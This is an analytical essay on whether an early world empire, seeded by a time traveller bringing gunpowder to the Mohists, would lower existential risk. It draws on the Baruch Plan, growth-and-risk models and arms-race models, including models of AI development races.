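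The philosopher Bertrand Russell had been making a similar proposal since 1945. The United States and its allies would form a confederation that controlled all atomic weapons, invite the Soviet Union to join, and be ready to go to war if it refused. He hoped the threat would be enough. But in a letter of 1948 he predicted that America would win such a war only after Soviet armies had overrun western Europe, which might then be lost to civilisation for centuries. He still thought the war would be worth fighting. Russell later denied having supported such a policy, then admitted it in a television interview in 1959.

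The American government tried to get international control by consent. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from the uranium mines onwards. It would inspect all countries, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs before they agreed on controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

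Each side proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their lead without any way of checking that the Soviet project had stopped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might not have accepted any plan that left him without one. The United Nations commission approved the American proposal in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept the plan from going further.

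The United States never issued an ultimatum, partly because it couldn't count on winning the war that might follow. It had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow its armies in western Europe. There were also moral objections. NSC 68, the government's 1950 policy review, noted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

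How much this tells us about the Mohists depends on whether the Americans held back mainly for moral reasons. If they did, a state determined to unite the world might have succeeded. But judging by the Harmon estimates, even a determined American government would have had trouble. By the time it had enough bombs to do great damage, the monopoly was almost over, and it would still have needed a huge army to occupy the Soviet Union. The Mohists would have had the same problem if producing enough guns had taken most of their lead.

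Bostrom considers a singleton plausible if a breakthrough in artificial intelligence gives one agency a decisive lead, because the agency could use it to stop others from catching up. Events in 2025 gave some reason to doubt that such a lead would last without such interference. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI had previewed o1. A lead of a few months might still be decisive if AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined in *AI 2027* (2025), but in their scenario China also steals an advanced American model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state dominance. The leading country would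 then have to hide its lead or defend it while it was still vulnerable to sabotage. The Mohists would have an easier task with gunpowder, since their enemies wouldn't know what was coming.

### The cost of conquest

Estimates of the deaths caused by the Mongol conquests range from about 20 million to nearly 60 million, or between 5% and 15% of a world population of perhaps 400 million. The range is wide partly because historians rely on population registers. China's registered population fell by about half during the thirteenth century, but some of the missing people had fled or escaped the count, and others died in famines and epidemics that might have happened anyway. Another participant in the time-travel discussion would have gone back to the 1170s and shot the future Genghis Khan before he could found his empire.

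The world of 400 BC had perhaps 150 million people, so a Mohist conquest proportionally as deadly as the Mongols' would kill between 7.5 and 22.5 million. Some of these deaths would replace those that actually occurred in the fighting among the Warring States and in Qin's very bloody unification of China. But most of the world wasn't about to be conquered, and the deaths there would be additional.

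This would be terrible, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom warns against founding a singleton by force, and notes that trying to prevent one can also be harmful and risky. States that expect to be conquered next have good reason to form an alliance, as Qin's rivals repeatedly did. The early date is an advantage here, because even the largest war between such an alliance and the Mohists, fought with crossbows and gunpowder, couldn't kill everyone. If Russell's ultimatum had come a decade or two later, when both sides had large nuclear arsenals, the attempt to unify the world might have caused the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

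The main existential danger of an early attempt is therefore what it would leave behind if it failed. Suppose the Mohists had an even chance of acquiring the lead, and then an even chance at each later step of using it in time, renewing it and holding what they had conquered. They would succeed one time in sixteen, or about 6%. If success again lowered the risk by five percentage points, the attempt would do more harm than good if failure raised the risk by more than a third of a point. The even chances are invented, and holding the whole world with horses and sailing ships looks less likely than even. A failed attempt would leave the competing states of China with gunpowder more than a thousand years early. Whether this would raise the risk by a third of a point depends on how much sooner the more dangerous inventions would follow.

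## What earlier and faster technology does to the risk

If the traveller gave the Mohists gunpowder, many later inventions would probably come sooner too, whether or not the conquest succeeded. The critic in the original discussion thought this was enough to make the plan a bad gamble. Some growth economists have concluded nearly the opposite about technology in general, that speeding it up usually makes humanity less likely ever to destroy itself. But their argument depends on how long people live with dangerous technology, and the Mohist plan mainly changes when they first get it.

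### Starting early and crossing quickly

Developing dangerous technology earlier is easy to confuse with getting through the dangerous period faster. If nuclear weapons had appeared in AD 445 instead of 1945, and events had then unfolded at the pace we know, humanity would have spent just as many years between inventing such weapons and becoming safe from them. Faster progress would shorten that period, whenever it began.

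The effects of earlier and faster technology depend on the kind of risk. State risk builds up with every year that people spend at a given level of technology. As long as rival countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, there is some chance each year of a war by mistake, even if nobody invents anything new. Transition risk arises once, when people introduce a new technology. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That danger ended when the test took place and the atmosphere didn't ignite.

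Suppose the dangerous levels of technology carry a state risk of 0.2% a year and humanity needs 100 years to cross them. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If humanity crosses the same levels in 50 years, the chance falls to about 9.5%. Starting earlier does not by itself change the risk, because a hundred dangerous years beginning in 445 carry the same 18% chance of catastrophe as a hundred beginning in 1945.

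Now suppose all the danger is transition risk, and humanity has to introduce ten inventions with a 2% chance of catastrophe each. The total is again about 18%, but it is the same whether the inventions take a century or fifty years.

For an early start to make disaster more likely, and not merely earlier, something that protects people would have to depend on the calendar.

### Adding up the risk by level of technology

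Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turn the first example into a general model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They first assume that the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, depends only on the level of technology, A. If X is the hazard rate summed over all future years, the probability that humanity survives is e^(−X).

The same sum can run over levels of technology instead of years:

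X = ∫ (hazard rate at level A) × (years spent per unit of progress at level A) dA.

As long as technology keeps advancing, humanity passes through every level once. Faster progress shortens the time at each level and therefore lowers X. This is true even when it makes the next decade more dangerous, because humanity would have to pass through those dangerous levels eventually.

If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary burst of progress, but a permanent increase in the pace of progress might make X finite. Suppose the yearly risk halves whenever technology doubles. If technology advances by the same absolute amount each year, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so each adds the same amount of risk and the total grows without limit. If technology grows by a constant percentage each year, every doubling takes equally long and adds half as much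 risk as the one before, so the total is finite.

Stagnation is the worst case in this model because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than it is now, but people would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. A traveller from today who restarts history in 400 BC would make people go through these dangers one more time.

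A sudden jump in technology amounts to a leap forward in time, which removes the skipped years from the hazard curve. The risk avoided depends on how dangerous those years would have been. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a ten-year leap occurring in 2024, assuming a current risk of about 0.1% a year and rising. The leap lowers X, the area under the hazard curve, by 0.011 and raises the probability of survival from about 65% to about 66%.

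If the traveller's gifts brought technology forward by two thousand years, the Mohists would instead skip years of antiquity and the Middle Ages, when nobody could have destroyed humanity. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the model, a commenter asked what happens if society is still far to the left on the curve, before the dangerous part. Under pure state risk, speeding through that safe period doesn't raise total risk, but it hardly lowers it either, because the whole peak still lies ahead.

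### The natural risk in the skipped years

Those two thousand years did carry some natural risk from hazards such as supervolcanoes and asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) that puts humanity's natural risk of existential catastrophe below one in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on long records of large natural disasters and on how long other mammal species typically survive.

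Our own survival also suggests that the natural risk is low. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been one in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, our survival is evidence of low natural risk.

At one in 870,000 a year, two thousand years carry a risk of about 0.23%. An early start could remove at most this much risk, and would remove all of it only if the skipped years disappeared from the total. That is much less than the "multiple percentage points" the proposer hoped for, and about a fifth of what a ten-year leap from 2024 would remove in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calculation. In the example with 0.2% a year, fourteen extra months at the dangerous levels would cancel the reduction.

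The low figure also means that people in 400 BC had no reason to hurry. Stagnation is dangerous for a society that can already destroy itself, and theirs could not. Humanity would have had to stay at that level of technology for at least 174,000 years before the natural risk added up to the risk of the dangerous century in the example. The economists' case against stagnation therefore barely applies to the world the traveller would visit, though it does apply to the world after 1945.

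Ord reaches a related conclusion in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he asks what would happen if every kind of progress moved ahead by a year. The answer depends on what ends humanity's history. If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would if an asteroid struck or the sun burned out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. If the end comes from something progress produces, such as a weapon that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, it also comes a year sooner. People then get the same history with an early year missing, which Ord compares to skipping a good early track on an album that steadily improves.

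Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He considers whether advancing progress might lengthen the future by bringing protection from natural disasters sooner, but he thinks there is little natural risk to remove, and progress seems to be adding larger human-made risks.

His analysis complements Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. When a leap forward removes a period of history, they count the risk that period would have contained, while he counts the life. In the Mohist case, the period contains some two thousand years of human life and almost no existential risk, so removing it would reduce the risk very little, whatever those lives are worth.

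### Why richer societies might be safer

The calculation so far takes the yearly risk at each level of technology as given and offers no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, an imaginary government that decides how much consumption society gives up to reduce the risk.

Let x be the share of possible consumption that people actually consume. The hazard rate is proportional to

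A^α × x^β.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the risk if people still consume everything they can. Consuming only half of what is possible cuts the risk to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep their old standard of living, spending the whole gain on safety, the risk is 2 × ¼, or half what it was. In this model, society therefore always has the resources for safety, as long as the planner values it enough to use them.

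When people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them and the future they might lose is worth less, so at first the planner adopts every risky technology and the yearly risk rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Eventually the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the yearly risk falls. The risk therefore follows an inverted U, which economists call a Kuznets curve. The usual example is pollution, which first rises and then falls as countries become richer.

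Wealth has this effect only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough. Economists describe the rate of decline with a number, γ. If γ is above 1, the benefit of consumption approaches a ceiling, the yearly risk falls towards zero, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly, and the sum of the yearly risks is still infinite. If γ is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate in macroeconomics. They cite studies of ordinary economic behaviour, such as how much people choose to work, and the same number may not apply to a civilisation deciding how much consumption to give up to avoid extinction.

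When γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain at any pace of growth, but faster growth can bring it much sooner. A society that stays poor could last a very long time because its yearly risk is low, while a growing one would quickly reach the higher constant level of risk.

In the simulation, the first year stands for 1949 and the yearly risk begins to fall around 2049. The planner discounts the future by 2% a year, so a benefit a century away counts for about a seventh as much as one today. Under this planner, the probability of an existential catastrophe after 2024 is still about 35%. That isn't a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the values partly to make the curve easy to see. But the simulation shows that a government can respond to danger exactly as its preferences require and still leave a large risk.

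Greater patience would help. In this model, cutting the discount rate by some factor has roughly the same effect as making society permanently richer by that factor. If the Mohist officials discounted the future at 1% instead of 2%, they would behave somewhat as though their subjects were twice as rich, and would start spending on safety earlier. This is probably the best argument for the empire from the growth models, though it depends on the officials' values and not on the early start.

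The empire might also be poorer than our world at the same level of danger. An early solo draft by Aschenbrenner described a "time of perils" in which people can destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that today's danger will pass. But according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online digest of his paper on the subject, he objects that the draft attributed the risk to consumption, when technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers him, because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. But technology in that model also determines how much people can consume, so danger and wealth still arrive together.

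The traveller would separate technology from wealth, at least for a while, because knowing how to make gunpowder doesn't by itself make people richer. The gap would narrow by the time the empire could build nuclear weapons, which require a large industrial economy, but it might not close. If the population grew as fast as production, the empire could have big factories and laboratories while most of its subjects stayed poor. The model implies that it would then tolerate more risk than we do.

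### When faster growth raises the risk

Transition risk weakens the case for speed. If doubling the pace of invention multiplies the yearly transition risk by 2^ζ, it multiplies the total transition risk from the same inventions by 2^(ζ−1), because they take half as long. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same danger however many others people are working on, and the pace doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total. This could happen if new technologies are dangerous in combination, or if the few people able to spot a problem have to watch several experiments at once.

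A planner who responds to the danger can change this result. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as ζ is below

1 + β / (γ − 1).

With the values from the simulation, the limit is 5 instead of 1, because one sacrifice can protect against several dangers. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates how much protection can be shared. The limit is still 1 before a society starts making sacrifices for safety, and a newly industrialised empire with poor subjects might well not have started.

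Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business website, if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, there can be a safest growth rate, beyond which total risk increases. That rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. If the world is already growing faster than the safest rate, slowing down reduces the risk, although 2PM takes the paper to show that danger "is outrun" and that slowing down mainly prolongs it.

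If every danger is a transition risk, complete stagnation is the safest course, because people never introduce the inventions that might kill them. Stagnation was still possible in 400 BC, though people would have remained poor. The Mohist plan would have ended that possibility. But in our own history people industrialised too, so this counts against the plan only if there was a real chance that nobody would ever have industrialised without it.

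The growth models also assume that everything advances together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result holds only if acceleration brings protective technologies forward as much as dangerous ones. The Mohist plan doesn't meet this condition, since the traveller would bring weapons and philosophy but very little medicine. Ord points out that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing certain parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than average. He suggests that moral and institutional progress may be among the good parts, and that it might even be worth delaying technological, economic and scientific progress somewhat. By this standard, the traveller should bring the philosophy but not the weapons.

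### What needs time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how much an acceleration can raise the risk if safety depends only on the passage of time. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology moves. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard X is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate falls too slowly for X to be finite, and the chance of surviving is zero.

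We can treat the Mohist case similarly. Suppose that wiser institutions halve the yearly risk from any given technology every 500 years, and that a society entering the dangerous period in 1945 faces a risk of 0.2% a year. Ignoring the small improvement during that period, the chance of catastrophe is as follows.

| Dangerous period begins | Yearly risk | 100-year crossing | 50-year crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
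| 1945 | 0.2% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 1445 | 0.4% | 33% | 18% |
| 945 | 0.8% | 55% | 33% |
| 445 | 1.6% | 80% | 55% |

A society that crosses the dangerous period twice as quickly can start up to 500 years earlier without facing more total risk. The 500-year figure is invented, but the table shows what the critic and the economists disagree about. If institutions need centuries to mature and faster technology doesn't speed that up, the critic is right to be alarmed. If nothing important depends on the date, every row should look like the first.

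The traveller would bring some of what protects us, including the idea that humanity could destroy itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan, who argues that this idea essentially didn't exist 300 years ago. People who got nuclear weapons before they had this idea might be slow to see what was at stake. The Mohists' descendants would have known it for centuries by the time they needed it, so on this point an early start with the right books could leave the empire better prepared than we were in 1945.

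Other knowledge comes from working with the technology. Engineers learned to make reactors safer by running them and studying what went wrong. They would have learned almost nothing about reactor safety from another thousand years without reactors, so an early start wouldn't deprive the empire of much of this knowledge. Faster development might, because it leaves fewer years to learn about each invention before the next one arrives.

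In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models this trade-off for AI development. He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and transition risk (which he calls step hazard). Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he finds that going more slowly adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each step unchanged. He then adds a stock of safety knowledge that researchers build up each month and that makes every later system less dangerous. Extra time helps only if research makes later systems safer, and nobody has measured how effectively it does so.

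Gan's numerical scenario follows the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he says his numbers aren't estimates. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the beginning lowers this chance to 40%. X grows by only 0.018 during the pause, because the first systems aren't very dangerous yet. At full speed, the hazard rate is 1.2 a month by the end of the 18 months.

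Delay therefore adds much less risk before the danger begins than in the middle of it. The proposer imagined that Mohist bureaucracies would be willing to delay dangerous technologies. Delaying nuclear weapons for a century before anyone had built one would add very little risk. But if the bureaucracies built the weapons and then held back the inventions that would eventually make the world safe from them, they would lengthen the dangerous period and could do more harm than officials who never thought about the matter.

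Political institutions are the strongest candidate for something that needs calendar time to develop. Generals can't get used to obeying judges just by reading a description of an independent court. People seem to develop such habits over generations, partly by suffering the consequences of not having them. The traveller could tell the Mohists how our experiments with government turned out, as the first respondent suggested doing for communism, but people often ignore good advice about disasters that haven't happened to them.

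It is much less clear that two thousand years of history gave us steadily better institutions. The atomic bomb arrived at the end of the deadliest war in history, and the second country to build one was Stalin's Soviet Union. Where institutions did improve, some of the improvement may have depended more on technology than on the passage of time. Mass newspapers needed cheap printing, and satellites made arms treaties much easier to verify. An empire that industrialised early might also develop such institutions early.

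This evidence is weak, but even a small safety benefit from waiting would make an early start harmful. Waiting two thousand years added at most 0.23% in natural risk. If the dangerous century carries a risk of 0.2% a year, the wait offsets that addition by lowering the yearly risk by a little over 1% of its value, to about 0.198%. It is hard to be confident that two millennia of law, science and political experience lowered it by less than that. They could conceivably have raised it, for example by producing nationalism just before nuclear weapons, but the empire has an advantage only if an early start lowers the overall risk.

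### Whether the empire would cross more quickly

An early start could still be worthwhile if it led to a quicker passage through the dangerous levels of technology. The critic assumed that technology would advance much faster under the Mohists than it did in our history, and over the whole period from 400 BC it would have to for those levels to arrive early. But the state risk depends on the pace at the dangerous levels, where the traveller's designs for cannon and crossbows would be of little use in getting from the first nuclear weapon to a lasting solution.

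The empire could well be slower at that stage. The world had roughly 2.5 billion people when nuclear weapons appeared, and an empire that reached nuclear physics a thousand years early might have far fewer, with fewer scientists among them. It is also doubtful that a single government would encourage invention as much as competing states do. If the crossing took 150 years instead of 100 at 0.2% a year, the risk would rise from 18% to about 26%, more than thirty times the natural risk the early start had avoided.

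The traveller could try to prevent this by bringing knowledge for the dangerous period, such as how to make vaccines quickly or how to lock a nuclear weapon so that a rogue officer can't fire it. Such notes might do more for safety than anything else the traveller brings. But they would have to survive for many centuries among people who couldn't yet use or test them, and it would be difficult to explain a lock for nuclear weapons without hinting that such weapons are possible.

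### Who does the planning

Economists can agree that wealth makes people value safety more and still disagree about what to do. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy accepts that, under fairly standard assumptions, a society that grows richer will "pivot to safety" and give up some growth for a better chance of survival. Clancy takes this as a reason to think safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. Aschenbrenner expects the same shift but argues for accelerating growth to reach it sooner, so that people spend fewer years in danger. Clancy calls that argument counter-intuitive, though it follows if people will face the danger anyway and only growth will make them willing to deal with it.

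Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the very fast growth that advanced AI might bring. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology if the risk can't be brought to zero. This changes only if the benefits of consumption can grow without limit, so that enormous wealth could make up for the risk of extinction.

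This conclusion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, although they recommend speed more often. Their planner can restrict how people use a technology but can't prevent its discovery, so dangerous levels of technology will come sooner or later and it is better to pass through them quickly. Growiec and Prettner's planner can refuse to develop a dangerous technology. Which model suits the empire depends on whether its government could stop an invention everywhere, for as long as it chose.

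Both models also fit the empire better than our history in one respect, because they assume a single planner in charge of the whole world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slower growth can lower the cumulative risk only if there is a severe and lasting failure of policy. Rivalry between states could easily be such a failure. A government that gives up a dangerous technology bears the whole loss itself, shares the safety with everyone else, and may find that its rival has kept the technology. Growiec and Prettner describe the same pressure among companies, which may hand decisions over to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. In such a world, growing richer might not make people much safer, however much each of them would pay for safety.

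## What a single government could prevent

The main argument for the empire is that it would end rivalry between states. Its officials would have nobody to keep up with, so they could test a new weapon for as long as they liked, or decide not to build it.

### War, arms races and failed cooperation

Jebari and Adler describe three ways in which a world system of governance would lower the risk of extinction. First, it would make war between great powers less likely. Jebari and Adler think only great powers are likely to use enough weapons to threaten the whole species. Causing a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, would require a large share of the world's nuclear weapons. They doubt that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause a nuclear winter severe enough for extinction.

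Great powers also endanger the world when they compete in peacetime, and a world empire would end this competition. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. A similar accident with smallpox could have been far worse, because smallpox spreads from person to person and anthrax rarely does. The Soviet Union had already joined a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. The empire would have much less reason to run a programme like this, since it would have no foreign enemy and a contagious disease would spread among its own subjects.

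Rivalry doesn't explain every reckless decision. In 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl civilian power station exploded during a safety test, although no foreign competitor was pushing the operators to hurry. A world government could have the same kind of accident if its engineers were afraid to tell their superiors about a problem.

Jebari and Adler's third channel is cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment and tests, withheld important data and spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Such behaviour might be fatal in a pandemic that could kill everyone. Some protective projects also require trust. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction, presumably because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards the Earth. A unified world could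 also spend less on armed forces, which cost 2.4 trillion dollars worldwide in 2023, although it might not spend the savings on safety.

These arguments are plausible, but the first is partly true by definition. Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, make cooperation much easier, and have authority that people see as legitimate. A Mohist world empire whose subjects hated it might not meet this definition. Jebari and Adler also restrict their argument to extinction, whereas in the comparison here, a permanent tyranny would count against a world system too.

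### Caring about everyone

Thorstad, who criticised Aschenbrenner's early draft, also thinks world unity would do too little to reduce extinction risk. As Jebari and Adler present his objection, a national government has an incentive to protect only its own citizens, while a world government would have an incentive to protect everyone. The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, so a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be about twenty times as strong as the American government's. China has 17%, so a world government's incentive would be only about six times as strong as the Chinese government's. Thorstad doesn't think increases of this size would reassure someone who believes the risk is high.

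As an example of the factor of twenty, suppose that a global system for detecting new diseases costs 50 billion dollars and prevents a trillion dollars of damage, spread evenly over the world's people. The American share of the benefit is 42 billion dollars, so the United States wouldn't pay for the system alone. A world government would count the whole trillion and build it. But it would make no difference to the many other projects that the United States would fund by itself, or that wouldn't be worth funding even for the whole world.

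Jebari and Adler reply that a world government would reduce the risk mainly by changing how governments have to treat each other, not by making them care more about it. The American and Soviet governments both wanted their own people to survive the Cold War, and each built thousands of warheads partly because the other did. Thorstad's calculation measures the incentive to leave a shared problem to others, but it leaves out war and arms races, where a government may do something dangerous because it wants to protect its citizens.

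Thorstad is also answering people who think humanity could survive for millions of years, which would require the risk to fall to almost nothing. The Mohist empire only has to be safer than our history. Suppose, generously, that caring twenty times as much made the risk twenty times smaller. Ord's one in six per century would then become one in 120. Over a thousand years, the total risk would fall from about 84% to about 8%, but humanity would still last only about 12,000 years on average. Thorstad could therefore be right about the very long future even if the proposer is right about the empire.

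### A race between two teams

Jebari and Adler's claim about security competition leaves open how much rivalry adds to the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman offer a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but say it also fits other races where being first is a great advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which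 team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. It also runs a 1% risk of disaster if it wins, but it wins only about half the time, so this risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. Each team is therefore better off cutting safety.

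As both teams cut safety further, winning becomes less valuable because a win is more likely to end in disaster. When safety has fallen to 0.5, another cut of 0.01 would raise a team's expected payoff by 0.005 through a better chance of winning and lower it by 0.005 through a greater risk of disaster, so both stop there. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both had kept complete safety.

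For any number of teams that know nothing about capabilities,

probability of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n),

or zero if µ is at least e × n. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a µ of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

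| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity always increases the danger, and extra teams usually do. But extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of capability) of 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

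More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader's level of safety then depends on how far ahead it is. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because more precautions would give the second team a reason to cut corners and overtake it. This complicates treaties, since inspectors who check that a rival is keeping a promise may also find out that it is close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to agree on anything.

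If the empire in the example had only one team, that team would have no rival to beat, so it would choose complete safety and the 50% risk would fall to zero. A real government would achieve less, because even a team in no hurry can make a mistake. A single government may also contain several competing teams. In the 1950s the United States Army and Air Force developed rival medium-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor. Two ministries of the empire might compete in the same way for the emperor's favour, though probably with less hostility than two nations at war.

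### When rivals would stop by themselves

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. This assumption is odd when the disaster is extinction, though it may suit a race for a profitable invention. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops it and finds that rival states might stop racing out of self-interest, without a world government.

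In the model, two states could develop superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. Each state either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but still can. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be much larger than 1.

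Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the safety of a racing state (0.85 here), and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. The advantage in speed from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, the state still does best to pause when

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

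For two equal states with the maximum winner's advantage (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race. If it is above 8.9, both pause, whatever they expect the other to do. Between these values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure what will win the race gains less from cutting corners.

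A state that is well ahead may slow down for safety while the weaker state tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, this happens for values of C between about 1 and 3.7. Subversion is an argument for an authority that can restrain both states, since the careful leader can't solve the problem alone.

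Racing looks less inevitable in this model than in Armstrong and colleagues' version, where C is effectively zero. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the race as a single decision by two unified governments, when in reality a party facing an election may care more about the next four years than about extinction. Each state must also be able to check that the other has paused. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

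C is also the cost as governments perceive it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments take the danger more seriously than they used to, citing two events from 2023: the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit and an American executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend isn't steady.

A world government therefore does the most good when states fear each other more than they fear catastrophe. Treaties and inspections might be enough if states fear catastrophe a little more than each other, and may not even be needed if they fear it very much. This suggests a less drastic version of the Mohist plan, in which the traveller brings the books but not the weapons. If several independent states came to regard the end of the world as far worse than defeat, they could get much of the empire's safety without conquest. The critic in the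 original discussion had thought a similar result sounded good.

There are other ways to restrain rivals. Jebari and Adler describe a proposal by Daniel Deudney, a theorist of international relations, for institutions that put nuclear weapons under the joint control of several separate authorities, all of which must agree before the weapons can be used. Every state would depend on this arrangement for its security, but none would rule the others. Jebari and Adler also cite Alexander Wendt, who argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable and guessed that it would take about 200 years.

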